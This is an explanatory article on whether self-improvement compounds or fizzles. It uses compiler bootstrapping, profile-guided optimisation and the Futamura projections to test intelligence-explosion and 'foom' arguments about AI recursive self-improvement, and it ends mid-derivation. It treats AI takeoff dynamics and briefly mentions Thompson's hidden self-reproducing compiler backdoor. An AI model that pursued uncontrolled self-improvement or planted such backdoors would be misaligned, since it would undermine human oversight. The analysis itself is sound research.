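# Recursive self-compilation: whether self-improvement speed-ups compound or fizzle

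## Compilers, speed-ups and the idea of a machine that improves itself

A compiler is a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run, and an optimising compiler also makes them run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, an engineer can use an optimising compiler on its own source code to get a faster compiler, then use the faster one on the same source code, and so on. This process is called recursive self-compilation. Compilers that can compile themselves have existed since 1962. They interest people outside computer science because they are a small and well-understood case of a much larger question, which is whether a machine that can improve machines of its own kind would produce a modest total gain and then stop, or whether each improvement would make the next one bigger.

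### What an optimising compiler may change

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C that people can read and edit. A processor runs only machine code, a long series of very simple instructions such as fetching a number from memory, adding it to another, or jumping to a different place in the program if the result is zero. A compiler translates source code into machine code.

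Any piece of source code has many correct translations, and some run faster than others. For example, a program might convert a list of 1,000 ages from years into seconds by multiplying each age by (365 × 24 × 60 × 60). A word-for-word translation recalculates the product in brackets for every age, which takes 4,000 multiplications in total. An optimising compiler calculates it once and stores the answer (31,536,000), so the running program produces the same list with only 1,000 multiplications.

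An optimising compiler must strictly preserve a program's input-output behaviour, which means that for every input, the faster version must give the same output as the slower one. Within that limit, the compiler can reorder steps, drop steps that have no effect, or keep a number close to the processor so that fetching it takes less time. It cannot make the age program account for leap years, even though a person might well consider that an improvement, because the change would alter the answers and a compiler has no way to distinguish a better answer from a wrong one. Compilers are designed on the assumption that the programmer wanted exactly the function in the source code, computed with less time or memory.

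### Speed-up, round and loop gain

The usual measure of such an improvement is the speed-up, the old running time divided by the new running time. If a job took 60 seconds and now takes 50, the speed-up is 60/50 = 1.2, and people call the new version "20% faster". It gets through 72 jobs in an hour where the old one managed 60. (The running time itself has dropped by a sixth, about 17%, which is a different number and easy to mix up with the first.)

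A round is one pass of a self-improvement loop, in which the current version produces the next. Whether the improvements compound or fizzle depends on the loop gain, which is how much further improvement one unit of improvement causes in the next round. In the table, the first round makes each of three systems faster by 10 points, where a point is 1% of the system's original speed. The systems differ only in their loop gain.

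| Loop gain | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | just under 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 33.75 | about 1,133 |

With a loop gain of 0.5, the gains shrink towards zero and the total never reaches 20 points. With a loop gain of 1, every round adds the same amount, so the total grows steadily without limit. With a loop gain of 1.5, each round adds more than the last, and after ten rounds the system runs at over twelve times its original speed.

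All three rows begin with the same 10, so the size of the first gain doesn't show which row a system is on unless something else links the two, as it does in the simplest model of a compiler. Even several rounds may not be enough to tell when the loop gain is close to 1. After three rounds, a loop gain of 0.9 gives 27.1 points and a loop gain of 1.1 gives 33.1, and noisy measurements could easily hide that difference. After fifty rounds, the totals are 99.5 points and more than 11,600.

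The top row shows diminishing returns, meaning that each further round, or each further unit of effort, yields less than the one before. Returns can diminish by one of these measures and not the other, and much of the argument about self-improving machines depends on the distinction.

### Good's argument of 1965

The best-known argument that a self-improvement loop could take off comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. People would need to invent only the first ultraintelligent machine. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion",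 which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument shows that each machine improves on the last, but not by how much. Even if the second machine is a better designer than the first, it may face a harder job, because the first has already made the improvements that were easy to find. If the job gets harder faster than the designers get better, each machine beats its predecessor by a smaller margin, and the sequence can continue forever with little total improvement. Good did not try to establish how large the improvements would be, and declined even to guess what principles the later machines would use.

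Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as numbered premises and identified this step as the crucial one. Chalmers called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers noted that the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit or has little to do with skill at design. It could also fail if returns diminish, so that a 10% increase in intelligence yields 5% in the next generation, 2.5% in the one after, and so on. That is a loop gain of one half, shown in the top row of the table. Compounded without end, these increases raise intelligence by about 21% in total, which is too little to count as an explosion.

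There is historical evidence that inventions get harder to find. Harris's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites Moore's law, the observation that hardware capacity doubles roughly every two years. The doubling continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put vastly more money and labour into semiconductor research. By one leading estimate, the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold over the period.

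Returns to research effort on chips fell steeply, but chips kept improving exponentially because effort grew fast enough to compensate. That growth came from outside, as companies hired more engineers and spent more money, whereas in Good's loop the machines have to supply the extra effort. Whether they would supply enough depends on how much more research a better machine does compared with how much more research the next improvement takes. The history of Moore's law provides evidence only about how much more research each improvement takes.

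As a fallback, Chalmers argued that the thesis need not hold indefinitely, because a hundred steps of decent size would be enough to produce a machine far beyond human intelligence. Chalmers cited Alan Turing, whose design ability was not very far above the average person's but who designed a computer, while the average person would have designed hardly anything of importance. Harris reports Thorstad's reply that this is evidence about one point on the scale, while the argument needs the thesis to hold across the whole range. Thorstad adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and did not design the first computer. This is a good answer to the Turing example, but the fallback is still possible, since nobody in this exchange has estimated the loop gain over the hundred steps that matter.

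Part of the problem is that intelligence has no standard unit. Chalmers conceded that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, such as a logarithmic one. One way around this is to consider a narrower ability that can be used to improve itself. Chalmers suggested programming ability, since people might build a system that programs better than they do, and that system might build one that programs better still. A compiler is about the simplest example, and its speed is easy to measure. But a compiler that compiles itself only becomes faster, and Chalmers did not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence.

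### How the compiler entered the argument

The compiler came into the discussion in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts as a book. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries.

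Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools and led a skilled team that did so for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of the funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argued that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He therefore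 questioned why a small team of AIs should be expected to take off when a team of gifted people with self-improving tools did not.

Yudkowsky replied on 25 November that Engelbart's loop depended on people. A computer might give its user a 10% advantage at some tasks, including a few that help to build computers, but a mouse cannot design a better mouse. Earlier in the same post, Yudkowsky had discussed the optimising compiler, where the output of one round can in principle feed into the next without human involvement. Even so, the process does not take off. Yudkowsky argued that making a compiler faster does not make it better at finding improvements, and that even a version built to get round this objection would level off after a modest gain. Removing people from the loop is therefore not enough, because the improvements must also sufficiently strengthen the part of the system that produces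 them.

In the replies that the book reprints, Hanson questioned the 10% figure rather than the compiler example. He asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better tools. He also asked why the word "recursive" should be kept for changes to the architecture of a mind, when many innovations in history had opened up new things for people to improve. Yudkowsky replied that the important quantity was "reinvestable improvement", the part that goes into better tools for making still better tools, and that office work contributes little of it. This is the distinction between a speed-up and a loop gain. A word processor could double the output of every office in the world and have a loop gain near zero if almost none of the extra output went into writing better word processors. Both men were relying on intuition about the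 actual size of the loop gain for computer tools, and Yudkowsky described the 10% as an attempt to be generous.

### Why the question is practical in 2026

In 2008 this dispute was about hypothetical machines. AI systems now write much of the code used to build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the share at more than 80% at one leading developer. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), dated 30 November 2026, describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

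Such a loop is generally called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps produce a more capable successor, which helps produce the next. Anthropic and AISI both reserve the term for the extreme case in which the system does all of the work and people do none, and Anthropic writes of that case, "We are not there yet." The broader sense is more useful for the arithmetic of rounds, because a loop that includes people also has a loop gain. The definition allows that gain to pass 1 before the last person leaves, or to stay below 1 afterwards, as it does for the compiler.

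## What happens when a compiler compiles itself

Compiler projects routinely use a compiler to compile itself, and the compiler stops getting faster after the second build. GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, is a free set of compilers for C and several other languages. When someone builds GCC from source, the default procedure compiles the compiler three times, according to GCC's *Makefile Targets*. Programmers call this a three-stage bootstrap.

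### Three builds and a fixed point

A compiler's source code determines what machine code it produces. How fast it runs also depends on which compiler translated it. Suppose engineers have added new optimisations to GCC's source code, and the machine has an older compiler installed. The three builds then go like this:

1. The old compiler translates the new source code, which gives stage 1. Stage 1 applies the new optimisations to everything it compiles, but it runs slowly, because the old compiler had no such optimisations to apply to stage 1.
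2. Stage 1 compiles the same source code, which gives stage 2. Stage 2 applies the same optimisations as stage 1 and also runs faster, because stage 1 applied them to it.
3. Stage 2 compiles the same source code again, which gives stage 3. Stage 3 is a copy of stage 2.

For example, suppose stage 1 takes 100 seconds to compile the source code, and the new optimisations make stage 2 run 1.2 times as fast. Stage 2 does the same job in 100/1.2 seconds, or about 83. Stage 3 also takes about 83 seconds, as would every later stage. The first speed gain is 20% and the next is zero, so the loop gain is zero. Building stage 2 took 100 seconds and saves about 17 seconds on every later job of that size, so it recovers that time after six jobs, but building stage 3 saves no further time.

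Stages 2 and 3 match because stages 1 and 2 are both translations of the same source code. A correct translation preserves input-output behaviour, so stages 1 and 2 must give the same output when given the same input. Both are given the compiler's own source code, and their outputs are stages 2 and 3. Mathematicians would call stage 2 a fixed point, because using it to compile that source code produces stage 2 again, unchanged.

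GCC builds stage 3 as a test, since it brings no extra speed. If stages 2 and 3 differ, according to GCC's installation guide, stage 2 has normally compiled GCC incorrectly, which is "a potentially serious bug". The compiler is a convenient test program because it is large and its developers always have it to hand. But on some systems the files always appear different, so the comparison is useless. A bug in the old compiler may also damage stage 1, in which case the guide suggests adding a fourth stage.

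A match does not prove that the compiler is correct. If GCC mistranslated a feature of C that its own source code never used, stages 2 and 3 would still be identical. They could also match if the compiler had been sabotaged. In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how a compiler could contain hidden instructions that it inserts into every new copy of itself, although they appear nowhere in the source code.

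### Why running faster does not mean optimising better

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about compilers depends on this fixed point. To get better at optimising, a compiler must produce faster machine code than before from the same source code. But that machine code is the compiler's output, and optimising a program must not change the program's output, even when the program is the compiler itself. Self-compilation can therefore make the compiler apply its existing optimisations faster, but it cannot add new ones.

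If a compiler's source code has no rule for moving a repeated calculation out of a loop, the self-compiled version doesn't have one either. It takes less time to compile the earlier program that converts 1,000 ages into seconds, but the resulting program still does 4,000 multiplications.

Yudkowsky also raised an exception. Some optimisation problems, such as finding the best order for a long list of instructions, have too many possible answers to try them all. A compiler could search until a time limit and then use the best answer found. A faster copy would search further before the limit, so its output could be better, and stage 3 could improve on stage 2. Yudkowsky thought this would not help much, and estimated that a first gain of 20% would lead to a total gain of only 25%. Compiler writers generally avoid such limits because the output would depend on how busy the machine was, and comparing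 stages 2 and 3 would no longer be a reliable test.

### Builds that use a record of the compiler's own runs

A compiler can produce better code if it has information that the source code doesn't contain. Source code shows that a program may go one of two ways at some point, but not that it goes the first way 99% of the time. Profile-guided optimisation (PGO) supplies that information. Engineers build a version of the program that counts how often each part runs, run it on a typical job, and then compile the program again with the counts, so that the compiler can focus on optimising the parts that run most.

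When the program is a compiler, the typical job can be compiling the compiler. GCC has a command for this, called the profiled bootstrap. It builds an ordinary stage 1 compiler and uses it to build a version that counts how often each part of its code runs. It then has that version compile GCC to collect the counts, and uses them to build GCC again. GCC's guide reports a speed-up of about 1.07 in compiling C programs, measured on version 3.3, released in 2003.

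The gains are larger for Clang, a C and C++ compiler from the LLVM project. According to LLVM's documentation, users report that PGO can cut compile time by 20%, a 1.25× speed-up. Phoronix's *LLVM Now Using PGO For Building x86_64 Windows Release Binaries* reports a 22% faster Clang build from the same method, which LLVM has adopted for its Windows releases.

Engineers can go further with BOLT, a tool that rearranges finished machine code so that parts that run together sit together. Its developers made it for large data-centre programs, but *BOLT* (2018) also describes tests of whether the compilers Clang and GCC would benefit. LLVM's *Optimizing Clang* gives timings for Clang 7 built with PGO and link-time optimisation, which optimises across all of a program's files at once. The BOLT profile came from Clang compiling itself.

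| Job | Change to Clang | Time before | Time after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling Clang | Add PGO and link-time optimisation | 253 s | 203 s | 1.25 |
| Compiling Clang | Then add BOLT | 203 s | 180 s | 1.13 |
| Compiling the MySQL database | Add BOLT to a build that already has PGO and link-time optimisation | 136 s | 126 s | 1.08 |

The total speed-up on Clang's own source code is 253/180, or about 1.41. This is a useful gain, but the separate improvements overlap. BOLT alone saved just over 50 seconds on the plain version of Clang, a speed-up of about 1.25. The other two methods together also give about 1.25, so if BOLT's effect were independent of theirs, all three would give 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56 and a time of 162 seconds. The measured time was 180 seconds, probably because the methods remove some of the same waste.

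The faster compiler also executes almost the same number of instructions as before. In LLVM's measurements, BOLT changed Clang's instruction count by less than 1%. The time saved came mostly from fetching instructions more efficiently. Misses in the instruction cache, the processor's small, fast memory for instructions, fell from 22 to 15 per thousand instructions.

The smaller gain on MySQL shows that the improvement is partly specific to the training job. When the engineers added a profile from compiling MySQL, the time fell a little further, to 125 seconds. Repeating the process on the same job would add very little, because the counts depend on which steps the compiler carries out, and a faster version carries out the same steps and would produce almost the same profile. Engineers can gain more by finding better training jobs, but those have to come from outside the loop.

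### A specialiser applied to itself

Some programs get much larger gains from being applied to themselves. A specialiser takes a two-input program and one of its inputs, and produces a faster program that needs only the other input. *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation* (Jones, Gomard and Sestoft, 1993) gives the example of a program that computes *x* to the power *n*. The general program tests *n* repeatedly to decide what to multiply next. If *n* is always 5, a specialiser can do that testing in advance and produce a program that just computes *x* × ((*x*²)²), which takes three multiplications.

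The most important use involves interpreters. An interpreter runs a program without translating it. It reads each instruction, works out what it means and carries it out. This is slow because it has to work out an instruction's meaning again each time the instruction comes up. An interpreter has two inputs, the program and the program's data, so a specialiser can work on it too.

The computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura noticed that a specialiser can also specialise itself, since it is a program with two inputs. The results are known as the Futamura projections. Jones and colleagues call the specialiser *mix*, so *mix*(*p*, *x*) is the program made by specialising *p* to the input *x*.

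1. *mix*(interpreter, program) gives a compiled program. It does what the original program did, without the work of interpreting it.
2. *mix*(*mix*, interpreter) gives a compiler. Compiling any program by the previous step means running *mix* with the interpreter as its first input every time, so *mix* can specialise itself to that input.
3. *mix*(*mix*, *mix*) gives a compiler generator, called *cogen*. When *cogen* receives an interpreter, it produces a compiler.

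The process then reaches a fixed point, as the three-stage bootstrap did. For any program *p*, *cogen*(*p*) gives the same result as *mix*(*mix*, *p*), so *cogen*(*mix*) gives *mix*(*mix*, *mix*), which is *cogen* again. Glück (2009), in *Is There a Fourth Futamura Projection?*, quotes Futamura's remark that a fifth projection is hard to imagine, because "there is nothing left to specialize with respect to". Glück also proves that a compiler generator can reproduce itself in this way if and only if some specialiser can produce it by the third projection. The proof holds even for a specialiser that does no optimising, so reaching a program that reproduces itself does not show how much faster anything has become.

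In 1985, researchers in Copenhagen became the first to carry out all three projections on a computer, according to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013). Jones and colleagues give these times for a later specialiser, which worked on a very simple programming language.

| Task | Slower way | Faster way | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a small program on its data | 0.085 s, with the interpreter | 0.010 s, with the compiled program | 8.5 |
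| Compile that program | 2.63 s, with *mix* | 0.27 s, with the compiler | 9.7 |
| Produce the compiler | 28.90 s, with *mix* | 3.37 s, with *cogen* | 8.6 |
| Produce *cogen* | 59.30 s, with *mix* | 7.13 s, with *cogen* | 8.3 |

These speed-ups are much larger than Clang's, but they do not multiply as they do in a hypothetical case in *Programs as Diagrams* (2022), where three projections with a tenfold speed-up each give a speed-up of 1,000. Each measured speed-up applies to a different task. The small program runs 8.5 times as fast after the first projection and gets no faster after the second, because the compiler produces the same compiled program that *mix* did. The second projection shortens only the compiling time. It takes 36 runs of the compiled program to make up the time spent compiling it with *mix*, but only four with the compiler, not counting the time it took to make the compiler.

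The gains also vary a lot between specialisers. Glück cites another for which *cogen* reproduces itself only 1.6 times as fast as the specialiser produces it.

### What researchers have proved about the speed-up

Jones and colleagues prove that their simple specialiser can give at most what they call a linear speed-up. Once the known input is fixed, a program might become 10 or 1,000 times as fast, but the speed-up has a fixed limit, however large the remaining input gets.

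The proof divides the steps of the original program into two kinds. Static steps depend only on the known input, so the specialiser can do them in advance. Dynamic steps depend on the remaining input, so they can't be done until it arrives. If a run of the original program has *A* static steps and *B* dynamic ones, the specialised program needs only the *B* dynamic steps, and the speed-up is (*A* + *B*)/*B*. If the specialiser finished after *K* steps, the original program can never do *K* static steps in a row, because the specialiser would have had to do all of them too and would have taken longer. So there are at most *K* − 1 static steps for every dynamic step, and the speed-up is at most *K*, though in practice it is far smaller. *K* is fixed before the remaining input arrives, so that input cannot affect it.

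The limit applies only to specialisers that use a few basic techniques. Jones and colleagues point out that larger gains are easy to think of if a specialiser can also discard unnecessary calculations or store results for reuse. *Lambda Calculi and Linear Speedups* (2002) proves a similar limit for the basic rules of one common style of programming. It also finds that the limit fails for another style, where a single rewriting step can produce a speed-up that grows with the size of the job.

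A change of method can speed up a program much more. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the previous two. A program that directly follows this definition recalculates the same earlier numbers repeatedly, and needs over 100 million additions to find the 40th number. If it stores each number as it goes, it needs only 38 additions. The answer is the same, so an optimiser could make this change without breaking the rule about input-output behaviour. But it would have to find the better method, and in 1993 Jones and colleagues regarded this kind of change as "more like artificial intelligence" than automatic specialisation.

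Specialising an interpreter can at most remove all of the work of interpreting. To test whether a specialiser reaches this limit, Jones and colleagues suggest taking an interpreter written in the same language it interprets and specialising it to a program. The result should run at least as fast as the program did by itself. Several specialisers pass, producing the original program with some of the names and the order changed. They have removed all of the waste that the interpreter added, but the original program is no faster than before.

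The loop can start again if someone writes a better specialiser. Glück shows that when an engineer gives a new specialiser to a *cogen* made from an old one, two steps produce a compiler generator whose behaviour is defined by the new specialiser. The third step rebuilds it using the new specialiser's own methods, which may change how fast it runs, and a fourth step changes nothing. This is very close to the compiler's three-stage bootstrap. Only the last three specialisers affect the result, so earlier improvements do not accumulate unless someone has put them into the newer ones. Glück says the series "stagnates" when there are no more new specialisers.

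### Chiang's use of the compiler, and two replies

In a 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers to argue against the intelligence explosion. He accepted that a compiler can make itself faster by compiling itself. But compiling it again only produces another copy, and compilers have improved since the 1960s because people wrote better ones. Chiang therefore saw bootstrapping as a real case of a program improving itself, but not as a reason to expect an endless series of improvements.

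Chiang made a similar point about AI. Suppose an AI as intelligent and capable as the average human programmer runs a hundred times faster for a year. In Chiang's view, this would be like locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with one programming task. More time doesn't necessarily enable that person to design something smarter than themselves, just as more speed doesn't give a compiler new optimisations.

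Yudkowsky and Chiang agree about the compiler but disagree about whether an AI would be like one. The compiler stops improving because its source code stays the same and it has to preserve its own behaviour. An AI that designs a successor can write new source code, use a different training method or build a larger system, and the successor is supposed to give better answers than the AI did. The proof that stages 2 and 3 match therefore doesn't apply.

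*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to Chiang, makes this objection with the example of computing power. A person cannot attach a second brain, but engineers can give an AI model far more computing power, and it can become more capable without anyone understanding exactly how. The reply also objects to the size of the steps in another of Chiang's examples, where someone with an IQ of 300 must work out how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350. Raising it by one point seems easier, and fifty such increases would add up to the same gain.

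The point about computing power is a good reason not to treat an AI as a compiler, but it does not show that the AI's improvements would compound. If people buy the extra computing power, the AI has not supplied its own next improvement. The argument about small steps works only if the fiftieth step is about as easy as the first. If the loop gain is one half and the first step adds one point, fifty steps would add less than two points in total. An AI that changes its own behaviour also needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. A compiler avoids this problem because it only has to keep the answers the same.

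Another reply is that we should look at the whole system that improves compilers, of which the compiler is only one part. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler argues that people and machines together already form an intelligent system that improves itself. No one could design a modern processor without computers, and programmers rely on software to write software. Tyler started out writing machine code on a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory, and spent much of the time fitting programs into it. High-level languages now do most of that work. Programmers also have refactoring tools, which reorganise source code to make it easier to improve, without changing what it does. In a separate talk, Tyler describes companies as self-improving systems too.

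According to *Until Its Time Comes*, another reply to the essay, Chiang believed that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole rather than in individuals. So Chiang and Tyler both describe a large loop of people and tools. Tyler calls it an intelligence explosion that is already under way, while Chiang takes it as a reason to doubt that a computer could have one by itself. Much of this disagreement is about words. In the broad sense of "recursive self-improvement", which Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also uses, Tyler is right that the loop already exists, but this does not show that its loop gain is above 1.

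AI systems such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work on code independently, according to Scientific American. This weakens a fair objection to Tyler's argument, which was that people had written the tools. When Tyler made the argument, a refactoring tool could reorganise a program, but it did not write the next refactoring tool.

A faster compiler speeds up only a small part of a programmer's work. Suppose a compiler engineer spends 48 minutes of an eight-hour day waiting for code to compile. Making the compiler 1.2 times as fast saves eight of those minutes, so the next version arrives less than 2% sooner. An AI that can write the new source code could save time in the other seven hours.

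## Adding up the rounds: a limit on the total speed-up

One round of self-compilation can help the next in Yudkowsky's exception, the compiler that searches for optimisations until its time runs out. He put the gain at 20% after the first round, 24% after the second and 24.8% after the third, levelling off at 25%.

### How 20% becomes 25%

Suppose the compiler can try a million arrangements of its own machine code in an hour of searching. The best one makes the new copy 20% faster, so the new copy can try 1.2 million arrangements in an hour. If the gain is proportional to the number tried, the second round's gain is 20% × 1.2 = 24%.

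| Round | Arrangements tried in an hour | Speed of the new copy compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 20% faster |
| 2 | 1,200,000 | 24% faster |
| 3 | 1,240,000 | 24.8% faster |
| 4 | 1,248,000 | 24.96% faster |
| Limit | 1,250,000 | 25% faster |

Two rounds give a total speed-up of 24%, not the 44% you would get by multiplying 1.2 by 1.2, because every round starts from the same source code. The second search has to find the first 20% again, and its extra speed adds only 4 percentage points. The first four rounds add 20, 4, 0.8 and 0.16 points. Each addition is a fifth of the one before, so the loop gain is 0.2.

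### The formula for the limit

Yudkowsky gave the figures without an equation. The model below is a reconstruction that reproduces them. Let *v*(*n*) be the compiler's speed after *n* rounds, as a multiple of its original speed, so that *v*(0) = 1. Let *s* be the fractional speed gain found in the first round, which is 0.2 in Yudkowsky's example. If every round has the same time limit and the gain is proportional to search speed, then

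*v*(*n*+1) = 1 + *s* · *v*(*n*)

The 1 is the speed of a copy built without the search, and *s* · *v*(*n*) is what the search adds. The first round gives 1 + *s*. The second gives 1 + *s*(1 + *s*), which is 1 + *s* + *s*². Each further round adds one more power of *s*:

*v*(*n*) = 1 + *s* + *s*² + … + *s*ⁿ

This is a geometric series, meaning that each term is the previous one times a fixed number. To add it up, multiply the whole series by *s* and subtract the result from the original. Everything cancels except the first term and the last, which leaves

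*v*(*n*) = (1 − *s*ⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − *s*)

When *s* is below 1, *s*ⁿ⁺¹ shrinks towards zero, and the speed approaches 1/(1 − *s*), the limiting speed-up. For *s* = 0.2 it is 1/0.8 = 1.25, as Yudkowsky said. As a check, another round changes nothing at the limit *V*, so *V* = 1 + *sV*, which also gives *V* = 1/(1 − *s*).

| *s* | Speed-up after one round | Limiting speed-up | Rounds needed for 99% of the total gain |
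|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 100 | 459 |

When *s* is small, most of the total improvement comes from the first round. The first round's share is 80% at *s* = 0.2 but only 1% at *s* = 0.99, where later rounds contribute the rest.

This model assumes that gains are proportional to search speed, so *s* is both the size of the first gain and the loop gain. If a search at the original speed adds 20%, each further unit of speed must also add 20%. The gains from a real compiler could easily fail to follow this rule. It might find all the easy optimisations in the first hour, for a gain of 20%, while doubling its speed would add only 2 points more. The loop gain would then be 0.02, and endless rounds would bring the total gain to 20.4%.

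### Testing a loop by giving it a push

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), written a week or so after the compiler example, describes a test for whether a system has a real feedback loop. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. His income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. Yudkowsky compared the ordinary self-compiling compiler to this single bond. The test is to give the man another $10,000 and see whether his later earnings rise. They will if he always invests half of any money he finds, but not if he buys one $100 bond a year regardless.

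The same test works on the searching compiler. Suppose an engineer lends it a machine twice as fast for the first round only. With *s* = 0.2, the next three copies have speeds of 1.4, 1.28 and 1.256, instead of 1.2, 1.24 and 1.248. The advantage shrinks to a fifth of its size each round, and the speed still approaches 1.25. If *s* were 1, the advantage would stay constant, and if *s* were 1.2, it would grow by 20% a round.

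In a comment on the post, Hanson objected that a loop in which each factor encourages the next does not necessarily produce accelerating growth. In the compiler with *s* = 0.2, for example, every round affects the next, but too weakly to keep the improvement going.

Yudkowsky also described an investor with $100,000 in bonds at 5% who reinvests 80% of the interest. This wealth grows by 4% a year without limit because the investor keeps the existing bonds and adds to them. The compiler goes back to the same source code every round and carries forward only a fifth of its speed. If it could keep each round's improvements and find another 20% on top of them every time, its speed would grow without limit, from 1.2 to 1.44 to 1.73 and so on. That would take a new supply of optimisations every round, which the fixed source code and the fixed rules for optimising it don't provide.

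### What happens at *s* = 1 and above

At *s* = 1, each round adds the compiler's original speed, so the speeds are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, reaching 101 after a hundred rounds. At *s* = 1.2, each round adds 1.2 times as much as the one before, so speed grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The speeds begin 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and after twenty rounds the compiler is about 225 times as fast as it was at the start.

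The formula 1/(1 − *s*) does not apply to either case. At *s* = 1 it requires dividing by zero, and at *s* = 1.2 it gives a meaningless speed of −5. The derivation relied on *s*ⁿ⁺¹ shrinking towards zero, which no longer happens once *s* reaches 1. The divergence at *s* = 1 marks the point where growth no longer has a ceiling. A compiler with *s* = 1 would still have a finite speed after any number of rounds.

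Forethought proves a more general version of this. If all rounds take the same time, a system cannot reach infinity by a fixed date, however much it grows per round, because only finitely many rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. The paper also recommends treating singularities as physicists often do, as signs of where a model must break down and something it left out must take over.

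The compiler's behaviour also doesn't change suddenly as *s* passes 1. After ten rounds, its speed is 10.5 with *s* = 0.99, 11 with *s* = 1 and 11.6 with *s* = 1.01, but after a thousand rounds, the speeds are 100, 1,001 and about 2.1 million.

Other models have a similar threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares how strongly better AI speeds up AI research with how quickly that research gets harder. Small improvements fade if the ratio is below 1 and compound if it is above. Burtsev finds that a process just above the threshold may at first look like ordinary acceleration, and that progress can be rapid below it, as with the compiler at *s* = 0.99. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call their three regimes fizzling out, knife-edge and self-sustaining. Growth at their knife-edge is exponential,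 whereas the compiler's growth at *s* = 1 is steady.

### Why small errors in *s* matter near 1

Climate scientists use the same formula to estimate global warming, and they have studied what happens when the loop gain is uncertain. According to *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007), doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would by itself warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. But warming causes more warming, for example because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. If each degree of warming causes a further *f* degrees, the total is 1.2/(1 − *f*) °C. Roe and Baker note in a supplement that at *f* = 1 or above "runaway growth ensues" and the formula is undefined.

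They also show that the formula multiplies a small error in *f* by 1/(1 − *f*)², the square of the amplification. The same holds for the compiler. If an engineer estimates *s* at 0.2 and the true value is 0.21, the limiting speed-up is 1.27 instead of 1.25. If the estimate is 0.9, the same error of 0.01 raises the limit from 10 to 11.1. If the estimate is 0.99, the true value is 1 and the speed-up has no limit.

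The errors are also lopsided. Roe and Baker illustrate this with an average *f* of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The average gives about 3.4 °C of warming, while values two standard deviations below and above it give 2 °C and 13 °C. They conclude that foreseeable progress in measuring the separate feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of possible warming. For a self-improving system, an estimate of 0.9 with a margin of 0.1 either way would allow anything from a fivefold speed-up to growth without limit.

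The formula is better supported in climate science than it is for compilers. It assumes that *f* stays the same as the planet warms. Roe and Baker found that two physical effects that would change *f* would together lower it by only about 0.01 over 3 °C, a warming of about 1% from the planet's average surface temperature of 288 kelvin. A compiler with *s* = 0.9 would reach its limit only if gains stayed proportional while its speed rose tenfold.

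### When gains are not proportional to search speed

Yudkowsky called the proportional assumption unrealistic. It implies that if an hour of searching makes the compiler 20% faster, raising the time limit to five hours would make it 100% faster. That would raise *s* to 1, so anyone could get unlimited growth by letting the compiler run overnight in each round.

Longer searches usually find less per hour. There are about 3.6 million ways to order ten instructions, but about 40 million ways to order eleven. A compiler that has just enough time to try every order of ten would have to be eleven times as fast to do the same for eleven, so being 20% faster hardly helps. A well-designed search also tries the most promising options first, so any extra time goes to poorer ones.

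The calculations that follow extend the compiler model beyond anything Yudkowsky worked out. Suppose that the gain grows with the square root of search speed, so that a search four times as fast finds only twice the gain. The rule for each round becomes *v*(*n*+1) = 1 + *s*√*v*(*n*), and at the limit *V* = 1 + *s*√*V*. This is a quadratic equation in √*V*, with the solution

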